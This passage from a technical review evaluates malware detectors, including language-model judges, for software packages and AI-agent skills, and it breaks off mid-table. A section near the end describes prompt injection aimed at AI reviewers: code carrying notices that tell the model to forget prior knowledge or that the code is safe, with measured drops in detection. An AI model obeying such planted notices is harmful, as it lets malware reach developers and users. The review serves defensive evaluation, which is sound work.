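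These results come from 10 malicious and 93 benign files, because running every configuration on the full set of 4,070 packages would have cost too much. With so few malicious files, missing one changes recall by ten percentage points. Four models made no errors in at least one configuration, but a detector with no false alarms on 93 benign files could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If 0.18% of uploads are malicious, the minimum implied by MalGuard's trial on PyPI, that detector's precision could be as low as about 5%. Ryan and colleagues also chose the shortest benign packages above 20 lines to fit the models' limits, which made the benign files easier in one respect.

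Ryan and colleagues then asked the models to explain what made 370 packages malicious, choosing from 47 kinds of indicator. About 92% of the answers included at least one correct indicator, but 74% also missed some indicators and reported others that weren't there. When a model reported a "payload dropper", meaning code that fetches a malicious program, it was right 16% of the time. The models often applied the label to any script that downloaded something. They also missed 75% of the cases in which a package's name imitated a popular one. Recognising those requires knowing which names are popular, which the code doesn't show.

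A model can reach the right verdict for partly wrong reasons. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the dataset, such as a label for a line the programmer had disabled, but there were far too many disagreements for this to be the main explanation. An analyst who trusted the models' explanations would spend time looking for behaviour that isn't there. The results also weaken the claim that LLM judges weigh a program's purpose, at least for these models, which seem to have relied heavily on familiar code patterns.

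A registry may not need a language model to read every upload. MalGuard, a conventional classifier, had a false-positive rate of only about 0.05% on PyPI, and a test on 93 benign files is too small to demonstrate a rate that low. The trial did not measure how many malicious packages MalGuard missed, so it does not prove that small models are better. It does support screening uploads first with a classifier that needs little compute and using the language model only on the packages it flags, much as Cloudflare does with scripts.

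### How a model caught the Axios compromise

Another way to save money is to have the model read only what has changed. Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic spent a Friday afternoon in March 2026 building a tool that does this. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes how the tool watched for new releases of the 15,000 most-downloaded packages on npm and PyPI. For each release, it downloaded the old and new versions without installing them, listed the differences, and asked a language model whether the changes were malicious. If the model answered yes, the tool sent Desimone a message.

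He wrote the prompt using only one known attack, in which criminals had compromised the PyPI package telnyx that same day. He finds language models "trigger-happy" by default, so he told this one to report only compromises it could identify with high confidence.

On the Monday night, the tool flagged version 0.30.4 of Axios, one of the most popular packages on npm. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions. They had added a dependency, a second package that npm installs automatically, and its installation script deployed the malware. A signature for the malware would have matched nothing in Axios's own files, but the list of differences showed that an established package had a new, unfamiliar dependency.

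Elastic's endpoint software had already raised alerts on a machine that had installed the package. The staff responding did not know how the machine had become infected until they saw Desimone's alert. He then struggled to reach npm, whose security address bounced his email, and published the details on social media.

The tool had raised no false alarms over the weekend, which Desimone found strange and thought might be luck or overfitting. He puts its workload at dozens of releases an hour. At 24 an hour for three days, it would have checked about 1,700, and no false alarms in 1,700 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.17%. At that false-positive rate, most alarms would be false unless at least about one release in 600 was malicious. Recall can't be estimated from one success either, because Desimone might never have learned of an attack the tool missed. The case is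 good evidence that a model reading version differences can catch a serious attack within hours, but it gives very little indication of how often one would.

### MalSkillBench and the cost of false alarms

Language models ought to be good at judging agent skills, because much of a skill is plain language that ordinary code scanners cannot interpret. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners made for skills, some of them in two modes, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills by having a language model with its safety training disabled insert attacks into ordinary skills. A coding agent then ran each result in an isolated container, and the researchers kept a skill only if they found evidence of the intended attack. Another 703 malicious skills came from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The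 benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

The last column of the next table assumes that 1% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Uses a language model | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Yes | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% | 2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 86.6% | 15.5% | 5% |
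| Snyk | No | 28.7% | 2.1% | 12% |
| VirusTotal | No | 21.6% | 0.1% | 69% |

Guo and colleagues call AI-Infra-Guard the most balanced of these. In their test, its precision was 85%, and it raised false alarms on 620 of the 4,000 benign skills. Among 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would flag about 87 malicious skills and 1,535 benign ones, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct. At the base rate of 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in two registries, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

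VirusTotal appears far more precise, but the comparison favours it. The benign skills had all passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Context Matters*), so the benign set probably contained few skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags.

The judges did worst on attacks that consist only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with the attack in their instructions. It flagged 35.8% of the skills that told the agent to put false or biased content into its answers. Benign skills also tell the agent what role to play and how to respond, so the model has to decide whether those instructions serve the user.

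Even 74.8% may be too high. An instruction attack counted as genuine if it misled the agent, or if the agent noticed it and refused. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether either had happened, and AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner used the same model. Attacks that GPT-5.4-mini tends to miss were therefore less likely to enter the benchmark.

Tools built for packages also transfer poorly to skills. When Guo and colleagues ran a version of MalGuard on the benchmark, it raised only four false alarms but caught just 15.1% of the malicious skills. It was trained on Python packages and had no features for detecting attacks written in English.

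### Few distinct attacks in the real data

The scanners' ranking depends heavily on which malicious skills the test includes. When the test was limited to the 703 skills from ClawHub, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, and AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Of those skills, 609 delivered malware in the same general way, and two accounts had published 569 of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials.

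This test mostly measures performance against one or two campaigns, so it lacks much of the breadth that would normally make real attacks more convincing than generated ones. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, the 703 skills shrank to 193. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 148 as malicious. The rest were benign, suspicious without clear evidence of intent, or dangerous by accident.

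Later reviewers examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed about only 95 and considered 34 benign. If they are right, the base rate in that study falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%. A scanner's measured error rate on real skills therefore depends partly on which experts labeled them.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Benign skills vary too, and a scanner trained on only a few kinds may flag the others. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources and removed duplicates, leaving 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained simple classifiers on the words in each skill's instructions. When they split the skills at random, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the benign test skills. When the test skills came from three sources excluded from training, it flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It still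 caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, so recall alone would not have revealed the problem.

The false-positive rate was probably high because the classifier learned to treat one source's style as the mark of a benign skill. About 97% of the benign skills left for training came from that source. Balancing the training data reduced the rate to 43.3%, which is still far too high.

Three ready-made scanners took the same test, all without a language model:

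| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, local mode | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0% | 0.6% |

SkillFortify flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), so an alarm on these skills was evidence that a skill was harmless. It had raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills that its developer generated for testing, and the difference between the two false-alarm rates is far too large to be chance.

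All 272 of SkillFortify's false alarms came from one collection of 455 benign skills. It flagged none of the other 90 benign skills in the test, which came from its own collection. This suggests that its perfect score held only for skills that looked the way the developer expected benign skills to look.

A scanner's results also depend on how much of a skill it reads. Wang and colleagues gave SkillSpector, made by the chip company Nvidia, only each skill's main instruction text, and its fixed-rule mode caught nothing. Yang and colleagues gave it whole packages, including scripts, and the same mode caught 52% of malicious skills and flagged 17.3% of benign ones.

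Wang and colleagues did not test LLM judges, which may cope better with unfamiliar sources because nobody has fitted them to one collection. But LLM judges' false-positive rates also vary widely between tests. Cisco's scanner, run with a language model, flagged 17.8% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, 36.6% in Guo and colleagues' test, and 67% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). Each team used a different model and different benign skills, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the skills.

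### Why the scanners on skill hubs err

Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had checked on the public hub ClawHub. Even if 5% of those skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught every one, almost nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

To find out why, they ran four scanners that hubs use and two from independent developers on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, and read the scanners' reports. They left out skills that were merely risky or suspicious, so the test was easier than real screening. The next table shows how three of the judges performed with different language models.

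| Judge | Model | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | $0.007 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | $0.51 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | $0.003 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | $0.010 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
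| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | $0.005 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | $0.017 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | $0.55 |

Changing the model often has the same effect as moving a threshold. Spending more did not reliably improve results. The best combination overall, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, was also among the cheapest. At a 1% base rate, about 13% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 3% for skill-vetter with GPT-5.4. Results for a single dataset could be much worse than these averages. On the 129 skills that Yang and colleagues kept from the earlier collection of 157, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

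Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. Access to passwords, keys or local settings accounted for 36%. One skill that makes phone calls got a warning because it sent its access key to the company that issued it, which is how such services normally check who is making a request. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker could exploit in theory but usually could not reach. In 12%, the scanner reported a real or supposed mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour, often just a missing declaration. Some scanners treated their own failure to read a whole skill as a sign of malice.

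The LLM-based scanners missed malicious skills 1,243 times across all the models. In about three quarters of those cases, the scanner had found the threat but rated it too low to block the skill, or dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. AI-Infra-Guard has a separate review stage for removing false alarms, and 324 of its 412 misses were threats it had detected and then dismissed.

Better detection of suspicious code would therefore fix only a minority of these misses. Judging the code's purpose is harder, although LLM judges are supposed to be good at it. A model prompted to accept plausible explanations more readily will clear the phone-call skill, but it may also clear a malicious skill that comes with a plausible explanation.

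A scanner's errors also depend on how it combines its rules with the model. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove those from the fixed rules, so adding it couldn't lower the false-positive rate, which rose from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%. SkillSpector's model reviews the rules' findings and can reject them. With Qwen3.6, this reduced the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0%, but GPT-5.4 added more false alarms than it removed.

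Clearer instructions can reduce some of the errors. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the mistakes they had found, and its average F1 rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

### Evidence from outside the skill

A judge that has trouble telling a skill's purpose from its text might do better with other evidence. Holzbauer and colleagues tried using the software project the skill belongs to. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

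The researchers took 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with a GitHub project that contained it. They checked whether each project's documentation and code explained what the skill did, and how old, active and popular the project was. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. A command that seems alarming in isolation may be normal for a project that manages servers, for instance.

This suggests that most of the original alarms were false, but 0.52% does not estimate the share that were true. An attacker can write documentation that matches a malicious skill, and the check would then make the skill look safer. Holzbauer and colleagues describe their score as an aid to sorting alarms, not a final judgement. They also found seven abandoned projects that an outsider could take over, affecting 121 skills on the marketplaces. A project's good history can therefore mislead, as it could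 with the Bitwarden package.

Truong-Le and colleagues instead let the judge see what a skill did when an agent tried to use it. Their sandbox allowed harmless steps and blocked dangerous ones, such as sending credentials to a stranger, but kept a record of what the skill had asked for. They tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, with the same language model making the final decision each time:

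| Evidence given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| The skill's text and code | 0.70 |
| Text, code and the sandbox record | 0.85 |
| Text, code, the sandbox record and matches from fixed rules | 0.89 |

The sandbox record made the largest difference. With all the evidence, the system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills (85%) and flagged five of the 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner with a small language model also caught 85% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 40 of the benign ones. This comparison does not show how much the sandbox helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

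Five false alarms on 60 benign skills is a rate of 8.3%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be from about 3% to 18%. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 9% of alarms would be correct at the 8.3% rate. As with any sandbox, a single run can also miss an attack that waits for a trigger.

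## What changes when attackers choose the input

Most of the tests so far used malware whose writers had not tried it against the detector. An attacker who can do that needs only one version that the detector misses, and can then send that version to every victim.

Recall does not limit how often such an attacker succeeds, because it is an average over past samples. Write D(x) = 1 if the detector flags item x, and D(x) = 0 if it passes it. Then:

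recall = average of D(x) over past malicious items

attacker succeeds if D(v) = 0 for at least one version v that the attacker can make

A detector could flag 95% of past malware even if every attacker could make a version that it misses. Suppose the 5% it missed all used an unusual type of installer that anyone could download. If other attackers noticed and switched to that installer, recall could fall to nearly zero without any change in the detector.

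### Twenty tries at a detector with 95% recall

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains by trying again. If each version independently has a chance m of getting through, the chance that at least one of n versions does so is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

With a 5% miss rate and 20 versions, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Share of versions missed | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
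| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To hold an attacker with 20 tries to a 5% chance of success, the detector would have to miss only about 0.26% of versions.

Versions of one program share most of their code, so an attacker who tries them one after another is not making independent tries. A detector tends to catch nearly all of the versions or very few, which makes extra tries less useful. Suppose it misses 10% of the versions of half of all programs and catches every version of the others. Its average miss rate is 5%, and with 20 independent tries at that rate, an attacker would get at least one past the detector 64% of the time. With 20 versions of one randomly chosen program, the figure is 44%. If the detector instead misses every version of 5% of programs and catches every version of the rest, tries after the first add nothing.

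An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to evade the detector. If the detector has a 5% chance of missing each of five independent tries, at least one gets through 23% of the time. If the attacker uses each failure to improve the next version, so that the chance of a miss rises from 5% to 10%, then 15% and so on, at least one of the five gets through 56% of the time.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, if they see them. They can write a signature from a flagged upload, and a registry can close the account that sent it. However, they do not always follow up. Koi's *two years 17k downloads* describes an npm package that imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' machines. A scanning project flagged version 1.1.6 in February 2024, and vulnerability databases recorded that version. The publisher kept releasing versions with the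 same behaviour, up to 1.2.1, but the databases listed none of them. Almost two years later, npm still offered the package, which had about 17,000 downloads. If a verdict applies to only one version number, trying again takes an attacker very little effort.

An attacker may also run a small test before a larger campaign. In March 2025, someone added a malicious file to the npm package typo-crypto. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the file, with medium confidence, to the group that compromised Axios a year later. Amazon's analysts think the earlier campaign was probably a testing ground, mainly because few people downloaded the file.

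Private testing is worse for defenders because they don't see the versions that failed. An attacker with a copy of a scanner can discard every version it flags and release only one that passes. The scanner's recall on that attacker's releases would then be zero, even if it had caught 95% of the versions tested. The open-source judge skill-vetter cost a tenth of a cent per skill with a small model, so checking 1,000 versions at that rate would cost about a dollar. Testing is harder to keep private on an online scanner if its operator keeps the submitted files and shares them with security companies, but the attacker still learns which version passed. A version that passes one scanner may also be caught by another, particularly one that uses different evidence.

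### What the attacker knows and has to preserve

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, what the attacker can change and what counts as success. The attacker's knowledge determines how much they learn from each failed attempt.

| What the attacker has | What a failed try reveals |
|---|---|
| The model itself | Which features raised the score, and by how much |
| Some similar training data and the list of features | An estimate of the same, from a stand-in model |
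| Scores | Whether the last change helped |
| Verdicts only | That the score is still above the threshold |

The FakeInstaller app in the earlier example had a weighted sum of 0.55 and a score of 0.63, above the threshold of 0.5. An attacker who had the model could see that adding features with weights totalling less than −0.55 would make the app pass. An attacker who saw only scores would have to experiment, but would notice if a change reduced the score to, say, 0.55. An attacker who saw only verdicts would get "malicious" for both versions and would not know that the change had helped.

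The attacker also has to keep the malware working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give four constraints on a realistic attack:

1. The attacker must have a way to make the change. Adding code to a finished program is often easier than removing it.
2. The altered program must still do what the attacker wants.
3. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
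4. The change must survive any cleaning that the defender does first, such as deleting code that never runs.

### From a feature list to a working app

Many published attacks change only the list of features. A researcher changes some of the numbers that describe a malicious app and reports that the classifier now classifies the list as benign. Nobody has made an app that matches the new list, and there may be no working app that does.

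Pierazzi and colleagues write φ(z) for the features of a program z. An attack on the features alone looks for a change δ that makes φ(z) + δ score as benign. An attack on a real program has to produce a new program, z′, whose features are usually not quite what the attacker wanted:

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

Here η stands for side effects. Suppose an attacker adds a benign feature with a weight of −0.8 to the FakeInstaller app by copying in working code from another app. If that code also needs a permission with a weight of 0.4, the sum falls only from 0.55 to 0.15, and the app still counts as malware. Side effects can also help the attacker, because one piece of benign code may add several benign features.

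Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether these difficulties stop evasion by writing software that adds code from benign apps to malicious ones without changing what the malicious ones do. They assumed that the attacker knew the whole model. They attacked Drebin's linear model and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of every weight so that no small group of features can determine the classification. They trained and tested both models on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018.

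| | Drebin's model | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps caught before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 (90%) | 4,108 of 5,952 (69%) |
| Caught apps that still evaded the model after alteration | 100% | 100% |

The 100% figure excludes apps on which the program-analysis software crashed. Altering the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the researchers to change more features, over 50 on average, but this barely made the attack more difficult because each piece of copied code supplied many features at once. Counting changed features therefore overstated how well Sec-SVM would resist a real attacker.

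The researchers installed and started each altered app in an emulator, which shows that it ran but not that every malicious function still worked. They also tested only static models. A detector that recorded the app's behaviour would have had different evidence, since the added code never ran. Within those limits, the result shows that a high average detection rate guarantees little when attackers can alter their apps. Drebin's model detected 90% of the original malware, but none of the same malware after a few minutes of automated changes.

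### Attacks on a classifier and its drift detector together

Many operators also send unfamiliar items to analysts, so a successful attack has to fool the classifier and avoid being sent to the analysts. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks that tried to do both in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The defender used a neural network to classify each item and either CADE or Transcendent to rank the month's items by how unusual they were. Analysts examined the 500 most unusual of 6,212 Windows files from BODMAS or 4,103 Android apps, and recognised any malware among them.

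The attacker did not have the defender's models but knew which features they used and had 10% of the training data, enough to build stand-in models. The researchers then searched for a single change that would work on all malware. For Windows files, they allowed changes to only 17 of 2,381 features, since changing the others might break the program. For Android, they assumed an attacker could add any of 16,978 features.

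Poisoning corrupts the training data before the defender trains the model, whereas evasion alters malware afterwards. In this study, analysts labelled every training item correctly, so the attacker could not pass malware off as benign. Instead, the attacker supplied harmless programs containing the same change that would later be made to malware, and the model learned to associate that change with harmless programs. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The next table shows how much altered malware got past the classifier alone, with the range across three stand-in models.

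| Items and size of the change | Evasion only | With poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest | 78% to 79% | 74% to 86% |
| Windows, largest | 96% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Android, smallest | 71% to 72% | 87% to 88% |
| Android, largest | 95% to 99% | Over 99% |

Poisoning clearly helped only with the smallest change to Android apps. In that case, the attacker needed 4,000 poisoned apps, eight times as many as the analysts examined in a month. The researchers also assumed that the defender added no other new apps to the training data. In most of the other cases, evasion was nearly as effective and needed no access to training data.

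The drift detectors made the attack less predictable. A larger change usually worked better against the classifier alone, but when CADE was also in use, enlarging an already large change could reduce the attacker's success, because the altered malware stopped resembling ordinary benign programs and moved up the analysts' list. Adding more poisoned items could also make the attack less successful, because CADE's network had to distinguish them all and pushed them away from the centre of the benign class.

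Transcendent gave much less protection when it used the classifier's own internal representation of each file. In that case, a change that moved malware well into the classifier's benign region also made the malware look typical of that region. As with any second detector, the benefit depended on how much its evidence differed from the classifier's.

Yang, Lie and Papernot changed lists of features rather than running programs, so side effects might make the Android attack harder than their results suggest. A change shared by every altered program would also be a good target for a signature once somebody noticed it, although the researchers did not test this.

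### Text written for AI reviewers

Attackers can put messages in their code for the language models that judge it. In the npm package that Koi found, the attacker included a line of text telling the model to forget what it knew and claiming that the code was legitimate. The line did nothing when the program ran. Koi does not know whether it ever misled a scanner, but Koi's own scanner, which looks for such messages, flagged it.

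Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a larger case. In March 2026, the company's analysts were investigating a surge in scripts that people ran on its network to relay internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI systems that the code was safe. The analysts then added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven language models judge them in a total of 18,400 calls.

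Some notices reduced detection, and a moderate number of them lowered one inexpensive model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers tended to have less effect or to backfire. In that case, another model flagged 91% of the scripts and treated the repetition itself as a sign of fraud. Across all the models, detection averaged 67% without notices, 53% when notices made up a very small share of the file, and 99% when they made up a large share.

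The last comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the notices, because file size also had a strong effect and the same notices take up a smaller share of a larger file. With or without notices, the models caught nearly all the smallest scripts but only 12% to 18% of the largest, which contained a little malicious code among a great deal of ordinary library code. A low detection rate for files with few notices may therefore partly reflect their size. The 23-point fall for the inexpensive model is better evidence because it comes from the same scripts with and without notices.

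When there were very many notices, some models returned garbled answers or refused to answer. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its calculations, but a working system still has to decide how to handle the script. If it lets the script through, the attacker succeeds even though the model never classified the script as harmless. The test included no harmless scripts, so it does not show whether a model that treats the notices as a sign of malice would also flag legitimate code that contains instructions for AI tools.

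False comments had almost no effect in an experiment on a related task. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked eight models to find accidental security flaws in 100 pieces of code, with and without comments claiming that the code was safe. The comments changed detection rates by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. False comments may be more persuasive when models judge whether code is malicious, because that judgement often depends on the code's purpose, whereas a flaw such as an unsafe database query is visible in the code itself. An adaptive attacker would also revise the comments after seeing the models' answers, which Thornton did not do.

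*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, found that superficial changes consistently misled models that look for flaws. *Sevra-Bench* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) sets up a more demanding test, in which the attacker writes both the code and the message that accompanies it. AWS forecasts that more malicious packages will carry hidden instructions for AI reviewers.

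### What hardening costs

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered malware by including some in its training data. Engineers look for the allowed change to each malicious item that the current model handles worst, keep the label "malicious", and train on the result:

quantity to minimise = average over items of [largest error that any allowed change can cause]

Training on altered malware helps mainly against the kinds of change that the engineers allowed. It can also cause false alarms, because it makes the model give less weight to benign features. In the earlier example, a legitimate messaging app avoided an alarm because its benign features had weights totalling −1.5. If the training changed that total to −0.5, the app's score would rise from 0.28 to 0.51, and the detector would flag it.

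Sec-SVM hardens a model by limiting its weights. Pierazzi and colleagues tuned it to lose no more than 2% of AUC, but it still caught 1,222 fewer malicious apps than the ordinary model, a loss of about 21 percentage points of recall. Each model used its own threshold, so a difference in false alarms may account for some of the gap.

Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the verdict on a particular item. Limiting the size of the weights gives a simple proof. If no weight exceeds 0.25 in magnitude and an app's sum is 2.5 above the threshold, changing up to nine features can lower the sum by at most 2.25, so the app still can't pass. But the number of changed features is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, since copying in a single piece of code may change far more than nine.

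Monotonic classifiers offer a broader guarantee. Their scores never fall when an attacker adds features, so adding benign code to detected malware cannot hide it. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, earlier research on Windows malware found that such classifiers detected 13% less on average and raised many false alarms. Engineers also had to select the features by hand. The guarantee does not apply if an attacker removes or replaces features. It also does not help if someone adds a small amount of malicious code to a benign app and the score rises but stays below the threshold.

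Another type of certificate comes from voting. Suppose a detector divides a file into 20 parts, classifies each separately and takes the majority verdict. If 15 parts look malicious, an attacker who rewrites any four of them can reduce the vote only to 11 against 9, so the file will stay flagged. The certificate does not cover an attacker who makes the file longer, which adds votes, and it does not help with malware the detector already misses. Classifying parts separately may also reduce accuracy, as it did when Raff and colleagues trained models on short chunks of files.

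Hiding the model did little to stop the attacker in Yang, Lie and Papernot's tests, who trained stand-in models on a tenth of the data and used them to get most altered malware past the classifier. That attacker knew the features, and keeping those secret as well might help more. An operator could also choose one of several models at random for each submission, but if an altered file evades one of three models, an attacker who submits it five times has an 87% chance of getting it through at least once. Running all three models on every file and acting on any alarm would prevent this, but the operator would then have to handle every model's false alarms.

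Query limits reduce an attacker's chance of evading a scanner. At a 5% miss rate, an attacker succeeds 23% of the time with five independent tries, compared with 64% with 20. But an attacker with four accounts has 20 tries again, and query limits don't apply to a scanner that anyone can download. Withholding scores and explanations makes each try less informative, but also makes it harder for an honest developer to find out why a scanner flagged a harmless program.

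Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before a language model reads it. Thornton tested this and found that it made the weaker models miss more flaws, because comments often contain useful information. Removing comments is even less suitable for agent skills, in which the plain-language text may be the attack. Giving the models the results of a conventional code analyser worked better. They then found 96.9% of the flaws, including 47% of those they had missed without help. However, the test favoured that method, because Thornton had first checked that conventional analysers could detect every flaw in the set.

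### Whether layers make evasion too expensive

Security companies can reply that attackers have to get past a whole system rather than a single model, and that each layer makes evasion harder. If three layers each missed 10% of an attacker's versions, independently of one another, one version in 1,000 would get past all three. An attacker who tried 20 versions would then have about a 2% chance of getting at least one through.

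*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Windows programs. Its system checks a file against about 2,700 public signature rules, then runs MalConv and a decision-tree model, and finally runs a model that analyses the program's behaviour in an emulator. It stops as soon as one layer raises an alarm. The system resisted altered programs better than the individual static models did, which supports the companies' argument.

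Most of the benefit came from signatures, which matched traces that the alteration tools had left in the files. The researchers had expected behavioural analysis to catch programs altered to mislead static models, since the alterations should not affect what a program does, but added content sometimes changed the recorded behaviour enough to lower the behavioural model's score. Some other signatures stopped working because they applied only to files of a certain size. Because the rules are public, an attacker could check which signatures an altered file triggers or evades before releasing it, so the results may overstate the protection against someone who adapts to the whole system.

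A layered detector also needs a policy for files that its layers cannot analyse. Ponte and colleagues found it better to let a file through when no layer could judge it, because flagging such files greatly increased false alarms. This policy is sensible for ordinary files, but an attacker can exploit it with malware that makes the analysis fail in every layer.

Attackers' behaviour suggests that defences force them to work harder. AWS reports that some attackers now maintain useful packages for weeks or months before adding malicious code, divide an attack among several packages that look harmless separately, or write code that stays inactive unless it finds signs of a real developer's machine. These methods all take more work than uploading obvious malware. AWS also reports that generative AI has made it easy to produce new variants with convincing documentation. AWS sells security products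 and gives no figures for how common any of these methods are.

Whether the extra cost deters an attacker depends on what an attack is worth. If each version costs c to make and gets through with probability p, an attacker spends c / p on average for each success. For versions that cost $1, reducing p from 5% to 0.5% raises that average from $20 to $200. Stolen credentials from one machine usually sell for $1 to $100, so the attacker would need between two and 200 victims to recover the $200. That might discourage someone who expects to infect a few machines, but probably not someone who compromises a package like Axios, which had more than 100 million downloads a week.

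## From a score to a decision

A detector only produces scores, and its operator has to decide which scores justify interfering with someone's software. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many alarms people have time to check.

### The cost rule

Suppose an item has a probability p of being malicious. Write C_FP for the cost of blocking a benign item and C_FN for the cost of letting a malicious one through, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and passing it costs p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

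(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 200 times as much harm as a wrong block, the operator should block any item whose probability of being malicious is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Among items at that threshold, 200 are benign for each malicious one, so blocking them and allowing them do equal harm.

The threshold for blocking depends only on the ratio of the damage from a miss to the damage from a wrong block, but that ratio varies from item to item. A miss in a package with millions of users does far more damage than a miss in an obscure one. If a miss in an obscure package does only twice as much damage as a wrong block, the threshold for that package is a 33% probability that it is malicious.

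The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, which match how often items are malicious, so engineers first have to correct raw scores for the base rate. For a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign items and used where one in 1,000 is malicious, a probability of 0.5% corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83. An operator who applied the 0.5% threshold to the raw scores would block items whose real chance of being malicious was as low as one in 200,000.

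Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 2,000 items with a true probability of 0.5%, analysts would expect ten to be malicious, but chance alone would typically move that count by about three. Attackers who test their code against the detector add to the problem by releasing the items whose estimated probability is misleadingly low.

### Block, hold, quarantine or warn

Most operators have more than two options, and each does a different kind of harm when the detector is wrong.

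| Action | Harm if the item is benign | Harm that remains if the item is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Block it before release | The publisher cannot ship, and users may miss an urgent fix | None from this version |
| Hold it for human review | A delay and some of a reviewer's time | None, unless the reviewer wrongly releases it |
| Quarantine it after release | Software that depends on it may stop working | Whatever it did before the quarantine |
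| Warn users | Some avoid it, and all may trust later warnings less | Damage to everyone who ignores the warning |
| Review it while it stays available | Some of a reviewer's time | Damage to everyone who installs it before the reviewer acts |

Adding the option to hold items for review replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose a wrong block carries a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 200 and a review a loss of 0.1, and the reviewer is always right. If an item has probability p of being malicious, the expected loss is 200p for passing it, 1 − p for blocking it and 0.1 for holding it. Holding has a lower expected loss than passing when p is above 0.05%, and a lower one than blocking when p is below 90%. The operator should therefore pass items below 0.05%, block those above 90% and hold the rest.

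Without reviewers, the operator would have to use the 0.5% threshold to block or pass every item in that wide middle band. Reviewers can examine these items instead, but only a limited number of them.

### Six reviewers or one

A hypothetical registry receives 50,000 new versions a day, 50 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious versions, and each alarm takes five minutes to review.

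| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
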